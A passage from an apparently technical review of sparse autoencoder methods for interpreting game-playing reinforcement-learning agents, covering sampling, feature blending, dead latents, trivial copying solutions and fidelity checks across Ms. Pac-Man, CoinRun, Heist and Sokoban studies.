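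Researchers also have to decide which channels belong in the vector. InceptionV1 splits some layers into branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first trained on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within the branch that suited it best, but later experiments on whole layers found many features spread across several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch. Researchers face the same choice with the Sokoban agent. Each move gives 900 vectors if they keep its three layers separate, or 300 longer ones if they join them, and an autoencoder trained on one layer cannot recover a feature that the network spreads over two.

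Gorton's results suggest that the square-wise method can find features that are hard to see in single channels. InceptionV1 has well-studied neurons that detect curves at particular orientations, and the autoencoder found latents for several of the orientations between them. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two latents for single curves and a leftover latent for both, and the leftover latent shrank as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty. These are examples from an early report, and Gorton doesn't claim to have tested them systematically. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, so it probably has to fit more concepts into its channels than a game agent does.

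### Sampling squares

Most squares on a game screen are plain wall or floor, just as most positions in a photograph are background. Gorton sampled only ten positions from each image, with probability proportional to the size of their activations. Suppose a frame has 250 plain squares with activations of size 1 and six squares holding objects, with activations of size 10. Sampling by size picks an object 19% of the time, compared with 2.3% for uniform sampling.

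Sampling squares by activation size works only if the interesting squares have large activations. In the Heist agent, strongly negative activations mark regions the agent still has to visit, and they fade as it collects keys, so sampling by size would over-represent the early part of each episode. Measures such as L0 and the share of inputs on which a latent is active need an unweighted sample, because the weighted one overstates how common objects are.

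Gorton shuffled the activations and trained on 5 billion in total over about 500 passes, which implies roughly 10 million distinct vectors. Taking a few positions from each frame makes especially good sense for games, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A million vectors could come from about 3,900 complete frames or from 100,000 frames at ten positions each. With 200-step episodes, the complete frames would cover about 20 mazes and the sampled frames about 500.

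### The agent's own play

Frames usually come from running the trained agent. This lets the autoencoder learn from the states in which the agent normally acts, but those states are a small and repetitive part of what the network can process.

Ms. Pac-Man on the Atari 2600 is an extreme case, because the ghosts' movements depend only on the player's past inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained a network that averaged 2,227 points with some randomness in its controls. With the randomness removed, it played the same game every time and scored 2,130 points, so recording more games would add no information.

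DuPlessie varies the games with sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the network's new choice. The network chooses once every five frames, so after any choice there is about a 6% chance that the game ignores the next two, leaving the network without control for 15 frames. Training also used random actions, at a rate that fell from 15% to 3.75% of all moves. DuPlessie dropped these when collecting activations, reasoning that the network no longer needed to explore and that sticky actions vary the games while keeping them close to the network's normal play.

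DuPlessie also found that the network often played well from states it would never reach on its own, such as those that followed ten seconds without a query for its next move. Its layers evidently compute something useful in those states, but a dictionary trained only on normal play may have no latents for it.

Even with sticky actions, consecutive frames remain similar. If the correlation between activations at neighbouring decisions is $\rho$ and fades geometrically with distance, then $n$ decisions estimate an average only as well as

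$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.98$, a game of 1,000 decisions counts for about ten. Shuffling stops a training batch from filling up with near-copies of one frame, but it adds no information. Playing more games does.

Playing more games can't remove a regularity that the level generator builds into every level. The Heist agent trained on unlimited levels because its small network failed to learn from a fixed set, but in every level the locks force the agent to collect the keys in the order blue, green, red. Ordinary play therefore never produces a frame in which the agent has collected the red key and still needs the blue one.

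### The coin and the wall

CoinRun's coin and end wall occur together, much like the cheese and the corner, and an L1 penalty tends to merge such pairs into one latent. In CoinRun, though, the wall is taller than the coin, so some square-wise vectors contain the wall without the coin, but every vector that contains the coin also contains the wall.

Suppose the network represents the coin as $(1, 0)$ and the wall as $(0, 1)$, each with strength 1. One possible dictionary has a coin latent and a wall latent. Another keeps the wall latent but replaces the coin latent with a blend in the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$. The table gives the best reconstruction from each dictionary.

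| Vector contains | Activation | Separate latents: squared error, total activation | Wall and blend: squared error, total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall only | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Coin and wall | (1, 1) | 0, 2 | 0, 1.41 |
| Coin only | (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.71 |

The bottom row never occurs in normal levels. On the other two rows, both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly and the blended one has a smaller L1 penalty, so its loss is lower however many levels the agent plays. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but if $K$ is at least 2, its loss is no lower with the separate latents.

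*Broken Latents* describes the same problem in toy models where one feature is active only when another is. The latent for the dependent feature ends up with both features in its decoder. All four features in that experiment were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space, so the blending came from co-occurrence, not from a shortage of dimensions.

A researcher who labelled the blended latent "coin" and increased it to test whether the agent seeks coins would also strengthen the wall signal. If the agent then ran right, the experiment wouldn't show whether it was running toward the coin or the wall.

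Moving the coin around adds the bottom row's case to the data. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and only two latents available, the separate dictionary has the lower loss once about a fifth of coin sightings are away from the wall, though the exact threshold depends on $\lambda$. Altering 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, but that may be too few to separate the latents.

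A real autoencoder has more latents than it needs, which creates another problem. With three latents, the dictionary with the lowest loss has one for the wall, one for the coin and one for the blend, because representing a coin beside a wall with the blend latent always gives a lower loss than using the other two. The "coin" latent would then be inactive at the end of the level, where the coin normally is.

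Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, found this kind of blending. They trained small networks on data that combined one of two features from each of two sets, much like a colour and a shape. Autoencoders trained on the networks' two-dimensional activations learned the four combinations and mostly missed the four underlying features. When 75% of the samples contained only a single feature, the autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably. An extra penalty on similar decoder directions didn't help. Anders and colleagues expect less blending with larger sets, because each combination would be rarer. Games with a few objects in fixed places are closer to the small sets they tested.

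Sticky and random actions change where the agent goes within a level, adding dead ends, near misses and awkward approaches to enemies, but they leave the coin beside the wall. Only different levels can separate the coin from the wall. Researchers can use such levels without retraining the agent, because a network without memory can process any screen they draw, including one with a coin in the middle of the level. A recurrent agent also needs a history, so researchers have to run it through earlier steps to reach the state they want.

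Varied levels also matter when training the agent. *Understanding RL Vision* proposed a diversity hypothesis, that networks become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied. If the hypothesis is right, a CoinRun agent trained on levels with little variety may have no separate coin feature. Collecting activations on more varied levels can show that the feature is missing but cannot create it.

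### Twenty-four Ms. Pac-Man networks

*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) is the most extensive test of an autoencoder on a game agent's own play. The agents are deep Q-networks, which have no separate policy output. For each screen $x$ and action $a$, the network estimates $Q(x,a)$, the total future reward after taking that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

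DuPlessie trained 24 of these networks for 20,000 games each. Each network had three convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and fewer than 880,000 parameters, and took only the current frame as input. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. Each trained network then played another 20,000 games with sticky actions, and DuPlessie trained one autoencoder per network on the activations of the last hidden layer. That layer has 512 units and no spatial grid, so each decision produced one activation vector. The autoencoders had 2,048 latents, four times the layer's width, and kept the 50 largest latent activations for each input.

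Because only a linear layer follows, the effect of each latent on the agent's estimates is easy to compute. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder column $\mathbf{d}_i$, it adds

$$\Delta \mathbf{Q} = f_i\, W_{\text{out}}\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

to the nine action values, where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output layer's 9 × 512 weight matrix. DuPlessie judged latents by hand, calling one interpretable if the screens that activated it had something in common and its effect on the action made sense for them. Most latents with a moderate activation frequency passed, but a large minority did not. The two papers describe four in detail, with 55 and 1410 coming from the single network of the earlier one.

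| Latent | Share of frames | When it is active | Actions it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.05% | Player moves left along the bottom | Up, or on to the left |
| 1410 | 2.39% | Player is losing its last life | Up and right |
| 748 | 7.97% | Player leaves the bottom-right corner after taking a power-up | Up or left |
| 63 | 0.56% | Player heads for the top-right power-up, or has a ghost to catch at the upper right | Up and right for the power-up, right for the ghost |

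These latents correspond to whole situations, which is consistent with using one activation vector per screen as input. Because the maze is fixed and power-ups start each game in the same places, the data can't show whether latent 748 responds to the corner, to the recent power-up, or only to the two together. DuPlessie calls it an excellent example of an interpretable feature because it serves one purpose, but a latent that blended the corner and the power-up would look the same in this data.

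Latent 1410 is the most surprising of the four. The game ignores the controls while the last life is being lost, so DuPlessie concludes that the network learned this concept without benefiting from it and must store it in superposition. Neither conclusion follows. A Q-network is trained to predict future reward, and recognising that no more reward is coming improves that prediction even if the choice of action no longer matters. An autoencoder can also recover a feature that has a direction, or even a unit, entirely to itself, so recovering this one does not show that it is in superposition.

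The study doesn't compare the latents with the layer's own units. DuPlessie says the units don't correspond one-to-one with features, but bases this on the general argument about superposition, not on a test of these networks.

### Counting the live latents

Between 70% and 85% of the latents in these autoencoders were dead on a sample of 2,500 games. DuPlessie notes that a finite sample slightly overstates the number of dead latents, since some that fire very rarely will look dead.

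The main claim is that the best-scoring networks had autoencoders with an intermediate number of live latents, while networks whose autoencoders had very few or very many tended to score badly. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 points gave $R^2 = 0.332$ (0.268 after adjusting for the number of terms), $F = 5.21$ and $p = 0.0146$. In the talk *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) put the range for the best networks at 400 to 550 live latents and suggested that this may be the "true" or "optimal" number of features for the game and the size of the network.

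The statistics are consistent, since an $R^2$ of 0.332 with 24 points and two slope terms gives an $F$ of about 5.2. But the curve leaves two-thirds of the variation in score unexplained, and with only 24 networks, a few at the extremes can determine how much it bends. "Predict" in the title refers to the fit on these same networks, not to a forecast for new ones.

The weak networks with few live latents may also have a simpler explanation. Weak players tend to lose their lives early, so 20,000 of their games contain fewer and less varied screens than 20,000 games by strong players, and less varied screens need fewer latents. The live count would then reflect the score more than the number of features the network needs. Giving every autoencoder the same screens, drawn from all 24 players, would test this. This explanation doesn't account for the weak networks with many live latents.

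With 70% to 85% of the 2,048 latents dead, about 310 to 610 remain, so the expansion factor among live latents is 0.6 to 1.2 instead of 4. In 17 of the 24 autoencoders, fewer latents were live than the layer's 512 units. A dictionary that small can still be useful, because a few hundred well-chosen directions may be easier to read than 512 units. But the dictionary was made wide because the layer might store more features than it has dimensions, and so few live latents offer little evidence that it does.

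The same numbers affect how often each latent is active. If 50 latents are active on every input, the average latent among all 2,048 is active on 2.4% of inputs, but the average live one is active on

$$\frac{50}{614} \approx 8\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{50}{307} \approx 16\%$$

of them. DuPlessie considers latents unlikely to be interpretable if they are active on more than roughly 10% of inputs or less than roughly 0.1%. The average reaches 10% when 500 latents are live, so in most of these autoencoders the average live latent is around or beyond the upper limit.

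The average can be misleading because a few latents that are almost always active take up many of the 50 places. If 20 of 400 live latents were always active, the other 380 would be active 7.9% of the time on average. All four latents in the table are active less than 8% of the time, so the autoencoders do contain some that are less active than average. Still, a value of $K$ suited to 2,048 working latents is probably too high for 400.

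### Why the other latents died

DuPlessie thinks the game needs only about 400 features and that extra live latents would not help. The talk lists other possibilities, including that a strong bias against superposition limits the network to its 512 units, or that the autoencoders failed to generalise.

Some outside evidence suggests that these networks use little of their capacity. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) reports that agents that learn value estimates, as Q-networks do, performed much better after gradual removal of their smallest weights left only a small fraction. This makes it plausible that a layer of 512 units carries far fewer than 512 useful features, although a network with few weights could still use every unit.

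Narrow data can also keep the number of live latents low, even if the network has no such limit. An autoencoder learns latents for the activations it is trained on, so if 20,000 games on the same maze contain only a few hundred kinds of situation, a few hundred latents are enough. The network might respond in many more ways to screens that it never reaches in its own play. Training a new autoencoder on activations from edited screens and other players' games would show whether the number of live latents rises.

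The training procedure may also be to blame. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on a range of models. All the language models allowed autoencoders with no dead latents, while the protein model AlphaFold3 gave 72%. They traced much of the difference to the mean of the activations. Before training, when the biases are zero, the input to latent $i$ is

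$$z_i = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{varies with the input}},$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's row of encoder weights and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation. If the constant part is large and negative, the ReLU always gives zero. If it is positive but smaller than that of other latents, the latent never gets into the top $K$. In both cases the latent's encoder weights get no gradient from the main loss and cannot learn their way out.

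The severity depends on $\gamma = \lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert / \lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert$, the size of the mean relative to the size of the variation around it. For a TopK autoencoder with $n$ latents, Simon and colleagues derive the share that start out dead as approximately

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_K - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_K = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{K}{n}\right),$$

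where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 test inputs. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ranking by $\gamma$ closely matched the ranking by dead latents, with a correlation of 0.89.

DuPlessie's settings, $K = 50$ and $n = 2{,}048$, give $t_K \approx 1.97$. A death rate of 70% to 85% at the start of training would then require $\gamma$ of roughly 3 to 5. The layer comes after a ReLU, so its activations are never negative and their mean is positive unless every unit is inactive. But units that behave like a normal variable cut off at zero have a $\gamma$ of only about 0.7. To reach 3 to 5, many units would have to be active on nearly every screen, which is possible in a game where most of the screen never changes. A single batch of activations would be enough to measure $\gamma$.

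Such latents can recover because the autoencoder's bias gradually learns the mean during training. In synthetic experiments with $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias came within about 1% of the mean after around 200,000 training steps of about 4,000 vectors each. Even if every Ms. Pac-Man game lasted 1,000 decisions, 20,000 games would provide only about 5,000 such steps per pass through the data. DuPlessie's autoencoders subtract a learned bias from the input, but the description of their training doesn't include initializing that bias at the mean or reviving dead latents.

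Dead latents receive no gradient, so an autoencoder may be unable to use them even when they would help. This weakens one of DuPlessie's arguments. Latent 63 responds to two unrelated situations, and the usual explanation would be that the dictionary is too small to give each its own latent. DuPlessie rejects this, arguing that the autoencoder could have used one of the dictionary's more than a thousand unused latents if separating the two situations had been worthwhile.

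Simon and colleagues also show that dead latents can make an autoencoder miss concepts that are present in the activations. On a layer of the protein model ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent. A standard dictionary of 2,048 latents matched 61, and one of 8,192 matched 73. Initialising the bias at the centre of the activations raised the count for the 2,048-latent dictionary to 100. The layer contained these concepts, so the standard dictionaries' low counts came from their training setup.

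Centring doesn't always prevent dead latents. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training with centred activations, because only latents aligned with those few directions reached the top $K$. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance, removed the remaining dead latents. A similar problem could occur in a Q-network's last hidden layer. Its 512 units affect the agent only through nine action values, so training directly affects at most nine directions at a time. If the layer's variance is concentrated in a few directions, most latents would die no matter how many features the rest of the network has.

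Training dictionaries with a different number of latents or a different $K$ would test the claim about a true number of features more directly. A few hundred features would be a reasonable estimate for the layer on that data if the best networks still produced 400 to 550 live latents with dictionaries of 1,024 or 8,192 latents. If the live count changed with the settings, it would mostly reflect those settings. DuPlessie's published results cover one size and one value of $K$.

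## Training the autoencoder on a layer with few channels

A sparse autoencoder for a language model usually decomposes a layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A convolutional layer in a game agent often has only 32 to 128 channels, so even a modest dictionary has enough features to copy every channel. The reconstruction error can then fall to zero without the autoencoder decomposing the layer.

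### The copying solution

The two-channel example included a dictionary with one latent for each sign of each channel. The same construction works for a layer with $d$ channels, where each channel $c$ gets two latents:

$$f_c^{+} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_c), \qquad f_c^{-} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_c), \qquad \hat{x}_c = f_c^{+} - f_c^{-} = x_c .$$

The encoder rows and decoder columns are the channel axes and their negatives, and all biases are zero. If channel 5 is −1.5 on some square, its positive latent is 0, its negative latent is 1.5, and the decoder subtracts 1.5 from channel 5. The reconstruction is exact for every input. At most one latent in each pair is active, so L0 never exceeds $d$.

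An autoencoder with 128 latents can copy a 32-channel layer by using two latents per channel, one for positive values and one for negative values. This takes 64 latents, and the other 64 can stay dead. Explained variance is 1, and the agent plays exactly as before when its activations pass through the autoencoder. L0 is at most 32, a quarter of the dictionary, but the latents are no sparser than the layer's own activations because each nonzero channel activates one latent. If the layer comes after a ReLU, its activations are never negative and 32 latents are enough.

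Infinitely many dictionaries can reconstruct the layer exactly, because any 32 perpendicular directions work as well as the channel axes. An L1 penalty favours some of these dictionaries over others. If a feature raises eleven channels by 1 each, a dictionary that copies the channels has a total activation of 11, while one with a single latent along the feature's direction has $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$. If the feature uses only one channel, both dictionaries represent it the same way. The penalty therefore discourages copying only where the network has spread a feature over several channels.

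A better penalty would not always prevent copying either. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) considers an idealised loss that counts active latents directly. As the weight on that count shrinks, training amounts to finding an exact reconstruction with the fewest active latents. Any 31 latents span at most 31 dimensions, and a dictionary contains only finitely many sets of 31. If the activations fill all 32 dimensions, almost every vector lies outside the spans of those sets and needs 32 active latents, as many as the copy uses. Fewer are enough only if the activations are sums of a few directions.

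If an autoencoder's L0 is well below the average number of non-zero channels, it isn't copying every channel. That average is usually close to the channel count in a layer with signed activations, but it can be much lower after a ReLU. Decoder columns that combine several channels are further evidence against copying. A simple test is the largest absolute entry of a unit-length column, which is 1 for a copied channel, 0.30 for an even mixture of eleven channels and about 0.4 for a random direction in 32 dimensions. A value near 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, because the channel may have a clear meaning of its own. In that case the dictionary is correct but adds no information beyond the channel itself.

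### Partial copies

TopK sets L0 directly. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the rule to find out how much sparsity alone helps image classification. TopK prevents an autoencoder from copying the layer completely when $K$ is smaller than the number of non-zero channels on a typical square, but the autoencoder can still copy the $K$ channels furthest from their means on each square.

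A layer of pure noise shows how well this works. Suppose 32 channels vary independently, each with a normal distribution of the same width. Copying the $K$ largest deviations explains a share of the variance of roughly

$$\mathrm{EV} \approx 2\big[t\,\varphi(t) + 1 - \Phi(t)\big], \qquad 2\big[1 - \Phi(t)\big] = \frac{K}{32},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and its cumulative version, and $t$ is the size of deviation that $K$ of the 32 channels typically exceed.

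| $K$ | Variance explained by copying noise |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 72% |
| 12 | 85% |
| 16 | 93% |

Real channels vary by different amounts, so copying the largest few usually explains more variance than it would for noise. For the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues kept autoencoders that explained more than 90% of the variance and had latents that looked interpretable on visual inspection. At $K = 16$, copying the largest channels would pass the 90% threshold even on noise. Copies of interpretable channels would also pass the visual inspection, and many of this network's channels are interpretable. At $K = 8$, which they used for their published examples, 90% is well above what copying explains for noise. It would be more informative to compare each autoencoder with a copy of the $K$ largest actual channels.

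### Choosing sparsity and width

Making $K$ very small causes a different problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that if some inputs contain more than $K$ features, the dictionary with one latent per feature isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it.

Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1, and $K = 1$. If the first latent's direction tilts by an angle $\varepsilon$ toward the second feature while the other latent stays fixed, the expected error on inputs that contain the first feature is

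$$p_{\text{both}}\,(1 - \sin 2\varepsilon) + p_{\text{alone}}\,\sin^2 \varepsilon ,$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ and $p_{\text{alone}}$ are the shares of inputs with both features and with only the first. The minimum is at $\tan 2\varepsilon = 2p_{\text{both}}/p_{\text{alone}}$. If the first feature appears alone ten times as often as it appears with the second, the best tilt is about 6 degrees. If the two cases are equally common, it is about 32 degrees, and the latent is no longer a clean detector of either feature.

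$K$ should therefore be at least the number of features present on a typical square and well below the number of non-zero channels, which leaves a narrow range on a 32-channel layer. A single Sokoban square can be a target, hold a box and lie on a planned route, and the last layer also represents the agent's next move across the whole grid. The number of visible properties can be computed from the simulator, but the number of plan-related ones is unknown.

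Reconstruction error is a poor guide to width, because a wider dictionary can almost always reduce it, if only by splitting features into narrower ones. The published settings differ widely:

| Agent | Layer width | Latents | Sparsity method | L0 / layer width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 32 channels | 128 (4×) | L1 with warm-up | Not reported |
| Sokoban | 32 channels | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 (16×, 32× or 64×) | TopK, $K$ = 4, 8, 12 or 16 | 12.5% to 50% |
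| Ms. Pac-Man | 512 units | 2,048 (4×) | TopK, $K$ = 50 | 9.8% |
| Game of Hidden Rules | 256 units | Not stated; more than 8,700 (over 34×) | L1 plus action prediction | Not reported |

The Sokoban row gives the range that Taufeeque and colleagues searched. They also searched five learning rates, which makes 60 possible combinations per layer. The count in the last row is a lower bound, inferred from a latent numbered 8720.

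In the Heist row, warm-up means that the L1 penalty starts near zero and grows during training, so that it doesn't kill latents before they have learned anything. The final strength of the penalty determines how sparse the result is. The autoencoders explained nearly 100% of the variance, but they could do that by copying their input, and without an L0 figure we can't tell how far they moved from copying.

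Ms. Pac-Man has the lowest ratio of L0 to width, but in a layer that follows a ReLU, L0 should be compared with the number of active units. If fewer than 50 of the 512 units are active on a typical screen, 50 latents are enough to copy them all. DuPlessie does not report how many units are active.

Settings also transfer badly between networks. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses $K = 32$ and an expansion factor of 16 for every layer of an image classifier whose layers have hundreds of channels. On a 32-channel layer, $K = 32$ would let the autoencoder copy its input completely. The study also ties the encoder to the decoder's transpose to avoid dead latents, but this would not prevent copying, because the copying solution already has tied weights.

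### Signed activations

Latents cannot be negative, although many of the activations they reconstruct are. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a bidirectional feature, one that uses both directions of an axis, needs two latents because ReLU and TopK autoencoders can add a decoder column but never subtract it.

For example, one channel in the Sokoban agent's last layer is positive on boxes and targets that are still unsolved and negative on solved targets, and the autoencoder has a separate latent for each sign. This split is convenient for a reader, but the copying solution would also produce it, so it does not show that the autoencoder separated anything the channel's sign had left mixed. The split is unhelpful if an axis holds one continuous quantity, such as how much closer the goal is on the left than on the right, because clamping one of the two latents to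 zero would remove the quantity only when it has that latent's sign.

The decoder bias also makes setting the latents to zero different from setting the channel to zero. Suppose a channel in the Heist agent ranges from −12 to 0, with strongly negative values marking regions still to visit, and its decoder bias is −6. A value of 0 activates the positive latent at 6, a value of −12 activates the negative latent at 6, and a value of −6 activates neither. Setting both latents to zero would therefore put the channel at −6, whereas setting the channel to zero would mark the region as having nothing left to visit.

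### One direction, several meanings

A dictionary can separate two features only if they have different directions. The Heist agent appears to use the same channels for several targets, with a different activation strength for each. Suppose a direction $\mathbf{v}$ has strength 1 when the target is the blue key, 2 for the green key and 3 for the red key. A single latent with decoder column $\mathbf{v}$ reconstructs all three cases exactly with an L0 of 1, so separate latents would not lower the loss.

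A ReLU latent cannot be active for the green key alone here. Along $\mathbf{v}$, the latent's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(ws + b)$, where $s$ is the strength. This is positive either above or below a threshold, so a latent that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3. Under TopK, competition between latents can limit a latent to a band of strengths, but the loss would still be no lower than with one latent, however many are added.

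The information is still in the size of the latent's activation. Many of the usual statistics, such as L0, activation frequency and precision, don't measure it because they depend only on whether a latent is active. A histogram of the latent's activation for each target would show the different levels. If the red key also raised a second channel, the red key's direction would differ from the blue key's, and the dictionary could separate the two.

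### Fidelity checks and how they mislead

Explained variance measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activations. The other two common checks replace the activations $\mathbf{x}$ with the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in the running network and measure either the agent's reward or how much its action probabilities change. A reconstruction that copies the activations exactly gets a perfect score on all three checks, and each check can also miss real damage.

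Explained variance gives rare features little weight. Suppose one vector in 256 contains cheese, which adds 3 along its own direction, and everything else in the layer has a total variance of 4. The cheese contributes about $9/256 \approx 0.035$ to the variance. An autoencoder that drops only the cheese would still explain 99.1% of the variance, even though the agent could no longer find its goal.

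**Reward** tests whether the agent can still play, but it may have little room to fall. The Heist agent collects an average reward of 9.99 from a game that pays out for reaching the gem, so an agent that takes clumsier routes and still gets there scores almost the same. Its autoencoders kept 99.6% of the reward at one layer and 102% at the layer before it. The autoencoder is unlikely to have made the agent better, and the extra 2% gives some idea of the noise in the measurement. A lower reference point would help too. If $R_{\text{mean}}$ is the reward when the layer's mean activation replaces every vector, then

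$$\frac{R_{\text{spliced}} - R_{\text{mean}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{mean}}}$$

shows how much of the layer's contribution the reconstruction keeps.

**Action agreement** is more sensitive. It compares the original policy $\pi$ with the spliced policy $\hat\pi$ on the same observation, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi(a \mid x)},$$

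which is zero only if the probabilities match. Averages are misleading here because most moves are forced. An agent that faces two real choices in 200 steps can get both wrong and still agree with the original 99% of the time. Averaging over decision squares alone avoids this. The divergence can also overstate the damage. Some Procgen actions do nothing in some games, and probability that moves between them raises the divergence without changing what the agent does.

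Action agreement on states the original agent visits doesn't show how errors accumulate, because one wrong turn leads to states where the reconstruction may be worse. The problem is greater for a recurrent agent such as the Sokoban network, where a spliced reconstruction affects every later computation. Taufeeque and colleagues selected autoencoders by explained variance and visual inspection, neither of which tests behaviour.

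### Training the dictionary to predict actions

One response to these problems is to make behaviour part of the training loss. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, published in July 2026, does this for a transformer agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees nine objects and puts them one at a time into four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each of the four shapes to a bucket, and the agent sees only whether each move succeeds. The study uses two rules, and no shape goes in the same bucket under both, so a single move is enough to tell them apart. The agent usually tries one rule first and switches if the move fails.

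The autoencoder's input is the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at the points where the agent chooses an object's coordinates and then a bucket. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1 + 0.1\,\lVert G(\mathbf{z}) - \boldsymbol{\ell} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the latents, $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ holds the agent's scores for its possible actions, and $G$ is a linear map trained with the autoencoder.

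To measure concept coverage, the study selected the latents for which the concept was present on at least 80% of the decisions where the latent was active. Recall is the share of decisions with the concept on which at least one selected latent was active. Group precision is the share of decisions with at least one selected latent active where the concept was present. The results come from 10,000 held-out samples.

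| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

Bucket precision falls to 0.513 because the selected latents overlap on correct decisions but are active on different wrong ones. For example, if five latents are all active on the same 80 correct decisions, and each is also active on 20 wrong ones of its own, each latent is 80% precise but the group is 44% precise (80 of 180). If the agent uses the buckets equally often, the group for one bucket is active on nearly half of all decisions.

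Bucket recall stays at about 1 when the precision threshold rises to 0.98, so a stricter selection of latents might give a cleaner group. But a latent that is active on only three decisions has a 1 in 64 chance of matching a given bucket all three times by chance, and the dictionary has thousands of latents. The study describes no separate sample for choosing latents, so chance matches may have raised recall.

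A dictionary can also have high coverage without a latent for each concept. Latent 8720 is active when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2, so it counts toward both "square" and "bucket 2". Each of the two rules has four pairings of a shape with a bucket, so eight latents, one per pairing, would score perfectly on all eight concepts without representing any shape or bucket separately.

The action term makes the autoencoder keep directions that affect the agent's actions even if they account for little variance, such as the cheese direction in the example above. It may also partly explain why recall was higher for buckets than for shapes. The agent outputs coordinates and buckets, so $G$ needs information about buckets but doesn't directly need information about shapes. The study reports no autoencoder trained without the term, so the size of its effect is unknown.

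The term also favours latents that follow the agent's actions over latents that follow the causes of those actions. In the mouse network, a channel that seemed to mean "the cheese is up" turned out to mean "go up", and a loss that rewards action prediction would encourage more latents like it. The term also does not separate features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no unsupervised reconstruction loss can do this reliably without further assumptions. If every coin in the data is beside the wall, the agent runs right toward both, and its action scores cannot be used to tell them apart.

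Another weakness is that $G$ reads the latents directly and bypasses the decoder. A latent can help $G$ predict the action while its decoder column has little effect on the agent, so clamping it would do almost nothing. A UCLA thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, avoids this by training its dictionaries to match the network's original output, so the reconstruction itself has to lead to the right moves. Its dictionaries kept 99.3% to 99.6% accuracy at predicting legal moves, close to the original network's 99.62%. However, because the dictionaries were trained to match the original output, their agreement with it is weaker as independent evidence of their quality.

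Neither kind of training prevents the autoencoder from copying the layer's units. If an agent computes its action scores linearly from the layer, $G$ can apply the same weights to the copied units and predict the scores exactly. Both error terms are then zero, and the L1 penalty is again the only part of the loss that favours a different dictionary.

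## Scoring features against channels and probes in a Sokoban agent

Scoring every latent and every channel against the same labels shows whether a dictionary improves on the layer it decomposes. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, and the channels scored slightly higher.

### The agent and its state

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Each level here is a 10 × 10 grid with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 at every step. Its observation has one pixel per square, and the network keeps that 10 × 10 grid until its final layers. Each square-wise vector therefore corresponds to one square of the board, which makes labelling easier than in the maze network.

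The network, DRC(3,3), is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM with three layers that run three times (ticks) per move, for nine sequential layers of computation. It has 1.29 million parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the fully connected layers that turn the final state into a move. Each layer receives the encoded image and a summary of earlier activations pooled over the whole board, which lets information cross the board without moving one square at a time. After 2 billion training steps, the agent solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set.

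The two grids that each layer carries from one tick to the next are the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$:

$$c_t = g_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot j_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

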